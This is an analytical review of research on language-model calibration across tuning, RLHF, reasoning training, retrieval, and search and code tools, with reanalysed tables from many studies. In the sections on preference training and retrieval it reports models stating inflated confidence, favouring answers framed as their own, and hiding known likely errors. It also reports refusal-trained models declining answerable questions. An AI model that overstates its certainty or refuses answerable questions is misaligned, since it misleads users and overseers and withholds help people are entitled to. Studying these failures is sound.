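Huang and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models more confident in languages where it barely improves their accuracy. Their clearest example is Yoruba, a West African language absent from the tuning data, in which confidence rose but accuracy did not change. A developer who checks calibration only in English would miss this. The broader claim that accuracy gains were "marginal or non-existent" fits GlobalMMLU better than MMLU-ProX, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 13.7% to 25.3% with OpenHermes and Mistral's rose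 from 23.8% to 31.2% with Tulu3Mixture. Mistral's ECE fell on MMLU-ProX even though its probabilities became more concentrated, presumably because its accuracy moved closer to its confidence.

### Weights, chat format and stated confidence

Chat models differ from base models in their input as well as their weights. A chat template wraps each message in markers that show whether the user or the assistant wrote it, and most tests of tuned models use one. The format itself could therefore be causing the miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by testing each tuned model on MMLU both with its template and with the plain prompt they gave the base model. Using the probabilities of the option letters, they got these ECEs:

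| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Average ECE rose by 0.131 when only the weights changed and by another 0.027 with the template, so the change in weights accounts for more than four-fifths of the increase. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% over the same steps, but the Brier score got worse for every model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the change to instruction tuning, but they tested finished models, so their comparison can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of any later training.

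The test was probably small. Fifteen of the 18 published accuracy figures exactly match a whole number of correct answers out of 285, which would be five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of a few hundredths by chance. The increase for Llama 3.1 70B with a plain prompt, from 0.057 to 0.080, could easily be noise. The increases for Qwen3 4B and both Gemma models are far too large to be noise.

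Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence directly, using P(True), a percentage, and a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". With the chat template, all six tuned models were worse calibrated than their base versions on all three. Average ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.29 for P(True), from 0.39 to 0.61 for percentages, and from 0.34 to 0.50 for the verbal scale.

Stated percentages look much worse than token probabilities in these figures, which seems to contradict the 2023 finding, but the two sets of tests used different tasks. Here the researchers asked the model how confident it was in each of four options in turn, so three-quarters of the answers it rated were false. When the options were presented as a model's own answers, its confidence in the four options for a question added up, on average, to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. The 2023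 tests asked for a model's confidence in answers it had produced itself. A model that rates almost any proposed answer highly will do badly when rating all four options, but may still do reasonably well when rating answers it produced, if those are usually right.

Confidence also depended on who appeared to have written the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the user's message to the assistant's, average confidence rose by 16 points when measured by P(True), 18 when stated as a percentage and 27 when stated in words. They call this ownership bias. GPT-5.2 showed it too, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, so part of a chat model's overconfidence is unrelated to the question.

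Preference training further raises the confidence that language models state. A reward for correct answers alone doesn't depend on stated confidence, but RLHF uses a reward model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that reward models tend to score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct, so a language model trained on those scores learns to sound confident.

Rewording a question can also shift a tuned model's answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the RLHF-trained chat version on paraphrases of the same questions. The base model was well calibrated on each wording, and pooling answers across wordings hardly improved its calibration. The chat model was more sensitive to wording, so its calibration score depends more on the prompt used to measure it.

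In a separate position paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the pattern to incentives. They argue that developers optimize accuracy and don't measure calibration, so nothing in the process corrects calibration when it drops. The experiments above don't test this claim about how companies work, but it would explain why the calibration loss seen in GPT-4 in 2023 was still present in open models released two years later.

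### After narrow fine-tuning, does a model still separate what it can't answer?

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model on one subject. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. The model then declined far fewer questions with false premises than before. This happened with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the protection that Zhu and colleagues saw from LoRA doesn't extend to every kind of damage.

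The likely cause is that every HotpotQA example has an answer, so giving any probability to "I don't know" increases the loss. Training drives that probability down, and the model learns a format in which people always answer.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the training had destroyed the model's information about which questions it could answer, or only its tendency to act on that information. They recorded the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading a question, and trained a probe (a small classifier, here logistic regression) to predict from these alone whether the question was answerable. The probe had high AUROC at every layer of the fine-tuned model. They then trained probes on the model as it was before fine-tuning and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned model. Those still worked, so fine-tuning had left the signal in place and in much the same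 form.

They also cite how quickly the behavior came back. After about 60 gradient steps (single updates to the weights) on examples that included "I don't know" answers, the model's score for recognizing unanswerable questions had largely recovered. Relearning a lost ability would presumably take longer.

The probes are the stronger evidence, because a recovering score can hide indiscriminate refusals. Shi and colleagues score honesty partly by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. Imagine a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions:

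| | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | F1 | Gap in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective model | 45 | 15 | 0.56 | 30 points |
| Model that mostly declines | 95 | 75 | 0.70 | 20 points |
| Model that always declines | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 0 points |

F1 goes up as the model becomes less selective about which questions it refuses, and something like this seems to have happened in experiments by Shi and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on medical exam questions, then retrained it on refusal examples with ordinary supervised learning. Its F1 rose on four of five honesty tests, but the gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank on all five, falling from 48 to 28 points on a test called Known-Unknown Questions. The retrained model was refusing more questions that it should have answered.

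The probes may separate false-premise questions from ordinary ones using features of the question, such as an odd combination of words, that have little to do with what the model knows. A model could keep that signal and still be unable to tell which of its medical answers are wrong. Shi and colleagues measured refusal, not calibration. Their results support the view that models still detect unanswerable questions but stop refusing them, and leave open how narrow training affects confidence in answers to answerable questions.

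The same distinction applies to preference training, but the evidence for lost expression is less complete than Kadavath and colleagues' experiment suggests. Xiao and colleagues fitted one temperature to each of their four preference-trained models. On questions like those they had used for fitting, this removed between two-fifths and three-fifths of the ECE, leaving errors of 0.06 to 0.11. Much of the miscalibration was therefore a matter of scale, but a single temperature per model couldn't correct all of it.

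### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers of reasoning models add a further stage of reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained this way as "systematically overconfident", but measurements from before and after this stage suggest that it adds less overconfidence than that description implies.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracks Qwen3-8B's calibration during training on mathematics problems with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. The model was tested on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), answering each problem eight times. Its confidence climbed steadily during training, and the paper's measure of its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

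That direction agrees with the theory, but most of the error was there before this run began. Qwen3-8B had already been through its maker's post-training, and AIME problems are hard enough to expose any overconfidence it had picked up. The AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so a few could account for a change of 0.05. Repeating each problem eight times reduces the noise in the model's answers but doesn't add more problems.

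Yu and colleagues also found only small changes under such a reward. By contrast, instruction tuning alone changed Gemma2-2B's average ECE by up to 0.27 in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but reasoning training seems to add to an error that earlier training created, and nothing in these runs suggests that it is the main source of a model's overconfidence.

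*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* describes systems that use stated confidence to decide which answers need a further check. If training raises stated confidence even slightly, a wrong answer can move past the cutoff and go unchecked.

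## What happens to calibration when a model is given retrieved documents?

Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so any change in calibration comes from how the model uses the added text. The effect depends mostly on what the documents contain. A document with the right answer usually brings confidence and accuracy closer together, while false documents can make a model wrong far more often while its confidence stays about the same. Ordinary search, which returns a mixture of these, improved the calibration of four small open models in the most direct comparison, though they remained badly overconfident.

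### How confidence should respond to a document

Suppose a model that has seen no documents puts 60% on answer A and 40% on answer B. It then reads a passage that names A, from a source that names the right answer 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in A should rise to

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86

If an equally reliable, independent passage names B, the two passages cancel and confidence in A should return to 60%. If a second such passage names B, confidence in A should fall to 27%. A passage on an unrelated subject is not evidence for A or B, so it should not change the model's confidence.

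Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, express similar expectations as five axioms. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering with retrieved text. The axioms compare a model's uncertainty about its answer before and after it reads a document:

| Model's answer | Document | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
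| Stays the same | Supports it | Fall |
| Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise |
| Stays the same | Is irrelevant | Stay about the same |
| Changes | Supports the new answer and contradicts the old one | Fall |
| Changes | Supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise |

The axioms assume that the documents are true and don't contradict each other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, drop that assumption and propose three rules:

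- When passages contradict each other, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given closed-book.
- Irrelevant passages should make no difference to its response.
- When no passage helps, it should answer from its own knowledge.

The rule for contradictions agrees with Bayes' rule when equally reliable passages cancel out, but not when two of them contradict a third. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one of the conflicting passages may be right and the model's knowledge may be out of date. They defend the rule as a cautious choice for calibration, not as the best way to find the right answer.

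### Supporting and contradictory passages

The early evidence was encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and its predicted probability of knowing the answer, P(IK), was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. Relevant articles also raised average P(IK) on TriviaQA, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. They had trained the model to predict P(IK) only on questions without documents, so it was applying what it had learned to a new situation.

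These results show that confidence moved in the right direction, but not whether it moved by the right amount. Kadavath and colleagues also found a weakness when they added hints to grade-school math problems, because hints taken from wrong solutions still raised P(IK), though less than good hints did.

Liu and colleagues tested false text more directly. They gave two open models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The models then answered and stated their confidence as a percentage. The questions came from HotpotQA and three other sets: Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, Bamboogle, whose questions take two steps to answer, and StrategyQA, which has only yes-or-no questions. The table averages the results over the four sets and over the three possible positions of the supporting passage:

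| Passages | ECE, Llama-3.1-8B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage alone | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.684 | 0.653 |
| With two contradictory passages | 0.492 | 0.491 | 0.504 | 0.494 |
| With two related but unhelpful passages | 0.142 | 0.131 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.163 | 0.121 | 0.549 | 0.606 |

Both models were fairly well calibrated when given only the supporting passage. Contradictory passages raised ECE about fivefold and left confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. (Liu and colleagues give the increase on two of the question sets as 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for DeepSeek, but these are percentage points.) Average stated confidence hardly changed, so most of the increase in ECE must come from the models getting many more answers wrong.

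For example, Llama was given a question about the home planet of Maggie's father in an episode of *The Simpsons*, along with three passages that named three different planets. It identified the disagreement, picked a wrong planet because the passage naming it seemed the most direct, and gave its confidence as 80%.

The test is severe because it includes two plausible false passages and only one true one. A careful reader could also pick the wrong answer, but would be less confident in it. When Llama was given only false passages, its ECE reached 0.777 and its AUROC fell to 0.416, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones.

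### Irrelevant passages

Irrelevant text does much less damage than false text, but Liu and colleagues found that adding two irrelevant passages raised average confidence even though the supporting passage was still there. DeepSeek's ECE rose by only 0.013, which is too small to mean much, but its AUROC also fell.

Soudani and colleagues found a similar bias in measures computed from token probabilities or from repeated samples. They sampled ten answers per question from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and computed seven measures of uncertainty. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about famous and obscure subjects, adding an irrelevant document lowered average uncertainty on every measure for both models. For Mistral, one measure of how much the sampled answers differ in meaning fell from 0.48 without a document to 0.05 with an irrelevant one and 0.03 with a relevant one.

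Part of that agreement may be harmless. If Mistral kept replying that the document didn't contain the answer, its samples would agree without the model having high confidence in any answer. Llama 2's average uncertainty fell only because of questions where the document changed the model's answer. On PopQA questions where the answer stayed the same, one standard measure of uncertainty rose from 0.897 to 0.909, close to what the axiom for irrelevant text requires.

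The failures were more serious when retrieval led to a mistake. Llama 2 sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading keyword search results. On those questions, disagreement between its samples, a measure of its uncertainty, fell from 0.320 to 0.128 when it should have risen.

Soudani and colleagues found that retrieval often lowered AUROC, except when they supplied a document they knew to be relevant. Ordinary retrieval therefore often made wrong answers harder to detect. A uniform drop in uncertainty wouldn't explain this, because it would leave AUROC unchanged. Liu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that retrieval raises ECE, but Soudani and colleagues didn't measure ECE.

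The standard measures leave out whether the document supports the answer. Soudani and colleagues added this information by multiplying a model's uncertainty by

1.20 − 0.05 × (old and new answers agree) − 0.05 × (support for old answer) − 0.90 × (support for new answer)

where each term in brackets runs from 0 to 1 and a separate fact-checking model scores the support. An unchanged, fully supported answer has its uncertainty multiplied by 0.2, while a changed answer with no support for either version has it multiplied by 1.2. With Llama 2 on PopQA, this raised the AUROC of one sampling-based measure from 0.638 to 0.725. Nearly all the weight falls on support for the final answer, so the check on the document matters far more than the comparison with the closed-book answer.

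Medical questions show how much the response to irrelevant text varies between models. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested nine models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions that come with explanations. They placed either the right explanation or three explanations of unrelated questions before the question, and read confidence from the probabilities of the options:

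| Model | Answers | No document | Right explanation | Three irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Right | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Phi-3.5 | Wrong | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 70B | Right | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 70B | Wrong | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | Right | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | Wrong | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Irrelevant explanations raised Phi-3.5's confidence in its wrong answers from 0.51 to 0.80, which doesn't support Ozaki and colleagues' claim that it behaved ideally. They also conclude that some models can tell whether a document is relevant, and Llama 2 fits that description better. Its confidence rose with the right explanation, mostly on questions it got right, and hardly changed with irrelevant ones. The confidence of PMC-LLaMA, which its developers had trained further on medical text, fell whatever the document contained.

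### One helpful passage among many

A search rarely returns only good passages or only bad ones. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, varied the mixture. They chose unhelpful passages that closely resembled the question, so that a model couldn't dismiss them at a glance, and measured confidence both by asking for it and by the agreement among 16 sampled answers. These are the Brier scores of a Llama model of about 7 billion parameters on RGB, a benchmark for answering with retrieved text:

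| Passages | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 |
| Ten unhelpful | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 0.208 | 0.026 |
| Five helpful, five unhelpful | 0.023 | 0.010 |

When confidence was measured by agreement among sampled answers, one helpful passage brought the score, where lower is better, far below its closed-book level, even alongside nine distractors. Doubling the number of distractors barely changed this result. A Qwen model tested in Chinese also improved with one helpful passage, from 0.250 to 0.078, but scored worse with five, at 0.150.

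Zhou and colleagues describe the models as extremely well calibrated when given a helpful passage. The Brier score alone can't establish that, because it also rewards accuracy, and much of the improvement may come from the models answering nearly everything correctly.

When the model was given only unhelpful passages, sample agreement became a worse guide to correctness than with no passages at all, while stated confidence became a better one. A model may state less confidence when it sees nothing useful but still give similar answers each time because it draws them from the same misleading text. The scores exclude refusals, so they cover only the questions the model answered.

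### Does ordinary search help or harm?

Liu and colleagues also tested four open models with passages from a real search of Wikipedia, three per question. Average ECE was above 0.4 for every model, which they present as a failure of calibration under retrieval. But a high ECE with retrieval doesn't show that retrieval caused it, and an appendix to the same paper reports that the models were worse without it. With the same prompt each time, the averages were:

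| Model | Closed-book | Keyword search | Neural search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.538 | 0.455 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.576 | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.563 | 0.418 | 0.429 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.682 | 0.520 | 0.548 |

Retrieval lowered average ECE in all eight comparisons and raised AUROC in seven. Liu and colleagues suggest that passages about the subject of a question help the model use information it learned in training and identify gaps in that information. A simpler explanation is that these models were very overconfident without retrieved documents, and retrieval raised their accuracy closer to their confidence.

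The closed-book figures also weaken the proposal that a model should return to its closed-book confidence when passages conflict or don't help. These models' closed-book confidence was further from their accuracy than their confidence with retrieval was. The rules work only if the model's closed-book confidence is already well calibrated, so Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning method also trains confidence on whether the model's answers are right.

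The grading may exaggerate all these errors. Liu and colleagues count an answer as right only if it contains the reference answer word for word, after minor clean-up. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared such matching with grading by a language model, which accepts "August 13, 1896" for "13 August 1896". On HotpotQA questions whose documents contained enough information to answer them, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy was 47.6% under matching and 67.5% under the model grader. When a grader marks right answers wrong, a model looks more overconfident than it is. Matching could also inflate the benefit of retrieval, because a model that copies from Wikipedia is more likely to use the reference wording than one that answers from memory.

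The artificial passages don't fully explain the errors with real search either. Llama's ECE averaged 0.273 with only irrelevant passages and 0.258 with only related but unhelpful ones. Mixing groups of questions can't produce an ECE higher than the weighted average of the groups' ECEs, so no combination of supporting, related and irrelevant passages like those in the controlled tests would raise Llama's ECE much above 0.3. With real search, it was at least 0.409. Wikipedia presumably contains few deliberate falsehoods, so a likelier reason is that a search engine selects passages that resemble the question, which makes its mistakes more convincing than text written to be unhelpful.

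### Answering when the documents don't contain the answer

A model can also respond to poor documents by declining to answer. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer, true or not, so a single false passage can be sufficient. They found that models abstain less with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%.

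A drop in abstentions after retrieval isn't necessarily a fault. Without retrieved documents, Gemini declined to answer every question in FreshQA. Those questions are about facts that change over time, so declining is sensible until the model has seen a current page. Retrieval can also reduce both abstentions and wrong answers. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts, retrieval lowered Mistral 7B's abstention rate from 29.8% to 11.8%, raised its right answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, and lowered its wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4%.

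The problem shows up when the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues labeled 115 difficult questions by hand, 52 of which had insufficient context. On those 52, the models did as follows:

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 60% |

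Gemini and Claude declined about half of the questions with insufficient context, so they did respond to the missing information, but about four-fifths of the answers they gave were wrong. With sufficient context, 85% of Gemini's answers and 96% of Claude's were right. The sample is small enough that each question with insufficient context counts for almost two percentage points.

Declining to answer whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, because on larger question sets the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes from memory and sometimes because a document supplied a missing piece. Joren and colleagues instead decided which answers to keep by combining the model's confidence with a separate judgment of whether the context was sufficient. For some models and question sets, this improved accuracy at the same abstention rate, so the models'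 confidence did not fully reflect what the documents showed. It made no difference for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue.

Zhou and colleagues found instead that unhelpful passages made a model abstain more often. Qwen2.5-7B refused 2.7% of questions when given no passages and 36.3% when given ten unhelpful ones. Of the questions it could usually answer without help, it refused 35.5% and got half wrong when given the unhelpful passages. When one of the ten passages was helpful, it refused no questions.

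The two studies can be reconciled because their models and documents differed. Joren and colleagues used models that declined a large share of questions without documents, then gave them documents that often contained the answer. The model Zhou and colleagues used almost never declined at first, and none of the documents they gave it contained the answer. In both studies, the documents influenced whether the models answered. Relying on the documents is reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer, but it makes bad documents harmful when the model does know it.

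Training a model to refuse can make this worse. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to say "I don't know" on questions it had failed closed-book. Given ten unhelpful passages, the fine-tuned model refused 67.8% of the questions it could have answered, almost twice as many as before. Another version, trained with helpful passages and no refusals, never refused but had a better Brier score than the original model.

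### When retrieval improves calibration

Retrieval reduces a model's overconfidence only if it raises accuracy by more than it raises confidence. This depends partly on how much the documents can add to what the model already knows. Suppose retrieval raises a model's confidence by 10 points whether or not the passages help. If retrieval also raises its accuracy from 20% to 45%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks by 15 points. If the model already answers 75% of questions correctly and retrieval raises that to 78%, the gap grows by 7 points.

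Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On HotpotQA, Natural Questions and Bamboogle, closed-book ECE ranged from 0.515 to 0.820, and retrieval lowered it in all 24 comparisons. On StrategyQA, where guessing yes or no is right about half the time, closed-book ECE was only 0.200 to 0.304, and retrieval raised it in seven of eight comparisons. Llama's ECE rose the most, from 0.200 to 0.296.

The quality of the search matters just as much. Calibration improves most reliably when the results include a passage that answers the question, even if most of the other passages are useless. It suffers most when several passages support false answers, whether the same one or different ones, because models rarely lower their confidence to match their reduced accuracy. When the results are unhelpful but not misleading, the effect depends on the model and on how its confidence is measured. Stated confidence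 sometimes becomes better calibrated, agreement between samples tends to become misleading, and some models refuse questions they could have answered. An agent that writes its own queries also influences which kind of results it gets.

Most direct measurements come from models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at spotting a false or irrelevant passage, but in Joren and colleagues' tests even GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered wrongly when the documents didn't contain the answer.

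## Does it matter whether the tool is a search engine or a code interpreter?

The type of tool seems to affect how confident a model is when it's wrong. In a direct comparison on one small model, search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers and a code interpreter lowered it. But calibration also depends on how much the tool changes the model's accuracy, as it does with retrieved documents, so search often improves calibration overall and code can make it worse.

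### Confidence in wrong answers

Xuan and colleagues compared search with a code interpreter in a pilot study of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. For each tool, the model answered directly, then with a prompt that let it call the tool, and finally after reinforcement learning had trained it to do so. The search tests used questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the trained search agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia rather than the live web. In the code tests, the model could write and run Python to solve problems from the AIME and from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

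Each cell gives accuracy, followed by mean confidence on the questions that the model missed in all three settings:

| Tool | Questions | Direct | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Natural Questions | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| Search | HotpotQA | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| Code | MATH-500 | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |
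| Code | AIME 2024 | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| Code | AIME 2025 | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |

Confidence on wrong answers rose at each step with search and fell at each step with code. The differences between direct answering and the trained agents were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues call this contrast a "confidence dichotomy" and conclude that search causes severe overconfidence while code reduces it.

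### Failures a model can see

Xuan and colleagues explain the pattern by how the two tools fail. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which gives the model a sign that something is wrong, although it can also run and print a wrong number. A search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The pages usually share words with the question, and the model may mistake that overlap for support. It may also be more confident simply because it searched.

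Questions with no answer are a good test of this idea, because a search still returns pages about them. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Models kept looking for evidence that couldn't exist, and the harm was greatest when a question left out information needed to answer it.

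Some of the overconfidence appears while the model is answering, after the search is over, so unhelpful search results don't fully explain it. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked search agents for their confidence after the last search and again after they had written the answer. No new evidence arrived in between, but the second figure had a higher ECE in all four models tested.

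Xu and colleagues also examined the output probabilities and hidden states of one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model stated its confidence after answering, it gave the digit 9 a probability of 0.57 whether the answer was right or wrong. A probe trained on its hidden states predicted correctness better just after the last search than when the model stated its confidence. The hidden states therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the stated confidence didn't reflect.

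The pilot study doesn't test the explanation for code directly, because its averages combine runs that crashed with runs that finished normally. If visible errors lower confidence, the drop should occur mainly in the runs that crashed.

The tools were also tested on different subjects, search on facts and code on mathematics, and the two trained agents used different training methods. The model's confidence on the math problems it missed started at about 0.97, so it had almost no room to rise, while its confidence on factual questions started below 0.88. Giving the same model both tools on the same questions would separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject.

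### What happens to the overconfidence gap

Confidence on wrong answers leaves out how many answers are wrong. Let a be accuracy, w the mean confidence on wrong answers and r the mean confidence on right ones. The overconfidence gap is then

gap = (1 − a) × w − a × (1 − r)

The pilot study doesn't report r, but it can be bounded. Assume that right answers get at least as much confidence as wrong ones on average, so that r lies between w and 1. The gap must then lie between

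w − a and (1 − a) × w

For direct answers to Natural Questions, this gives a gap between 0.724 (0.879 − 0.155) and 0.743 (0.845 × 0.879). The published w covers only questions missed in all three settings, so the calculation also assumes that the model is equally confident in its other wrong answers.

| Questions | Direct | Prompted | Trained | Measured ECE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.72–0.74 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.528 |
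| HotpotQA | 0.67–0.70 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.699 |
| MATH-500 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.43–0.47 | 0.12–0.20 | 0.151 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.692 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.85 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.687 |

The last column shows the measured ECE for the trained agents, which Xuan and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper. All five values fall within the calculated ranges. The paper gives no measured ECE for the direct and prompted settings, so those estimates depend more heavily on the assumptions.

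On Natural Questions, trained search narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 20 points, even though the model became more confident in its mistakes. Accuracy rose by 28 points, far more than confidence did. The gap could have failed to narrow only if the model's average confidence without search had been 68% or lower, and that confidence was 88% on the questions it missed in every setting. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by only 9 points and the gap barely changed.

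Prompting the model to use code had the opposite effect. On MATH-500, confidence on wrong answers fell by 6 points, but accuracy fell by 15, so the gap probably widened by 7 to 13 points. It also widened on both AIME sets. A 3-billion-parameter model that hasn't been trained to use an interpreter may lose more from using it badly than it gains from the calculations.

Training the model to use code improved both measures. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by 6 points and confidence on wrong answers fell by 10, so lower confidence accounted for most of the drop in overconfidence. This is the best evidence in the study that working with code can make a model more cautious. The trained agent was still overconfident by about 69 points on those problems, and its AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing. On MATH-500 its AUROC was 0.622, close to the trained search agent's 0.600 on Natural Questions.

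The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than it states. When this model was wrong, search made it more confident and trained code use made it less confident. The study doesn't establish that search worsened calibration, and on Natural Questions search more likely improved it.

Xu and colleagues measured this more directly, on a model more than twice the size. They compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after reinforcement learning for search. Both versions could search, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 46.2% and ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.427. ECE fell on all eight question sets except MuSiQue, so the trained model's confidence was closer to its accuracy overall. But average AUROC also fell, from 0.581 to 0.552, which means its confidence was slightly worse at picking out its mistakes.

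### A better search engine usually helps

If search causes overconfidence by returning unhelpful pages, a better search engine should reduce it. Xuan and colleagues tested their trained agents on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 factual questions, first with the 2018 Wikipedia copy and then with a commercial web search service. With Wikipedia, the 3-billion-parameter agent was right 34.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.610. With web search, the same agent with the same weights was right 76.2% of the time. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, its average confidence could be at most 24 points above its accuracy. It became far less overconfident because it found more of the answers.

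Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, made a similar comparison with larger models and tighter controls. They took 830 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find but easy to check, and built a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People verified that the collection contained the evidence for each answer. Each agent wrote its own queries and received the first 512 tokens of the top five documents. Chen and colleagues ran the agents with a keyword search engine called BM25 and with a stronger neural one, Qwen3-Embed-8B:

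| Model | Accuracy, keyword | Accuracy, neural | Calibration error, keyword | Calibration error, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 69.0 | 54.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 12.6 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 29.8 | 24.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 22.0 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 29.3 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 51.6 | 44.1 |
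| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 46.5 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 57.4 | 59.8 |

The better search engine raised every model's accuracy and lowered calibration error for seven of the nine, all except o3 and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, so it hardly behaved as a search agent. The result for o3 is harder to explain. The root-mean-square calibration error used here, as in Humanity's Last Exam, doesn't show the direction of the error, so o3 may have become more overconfident or become underconfident.

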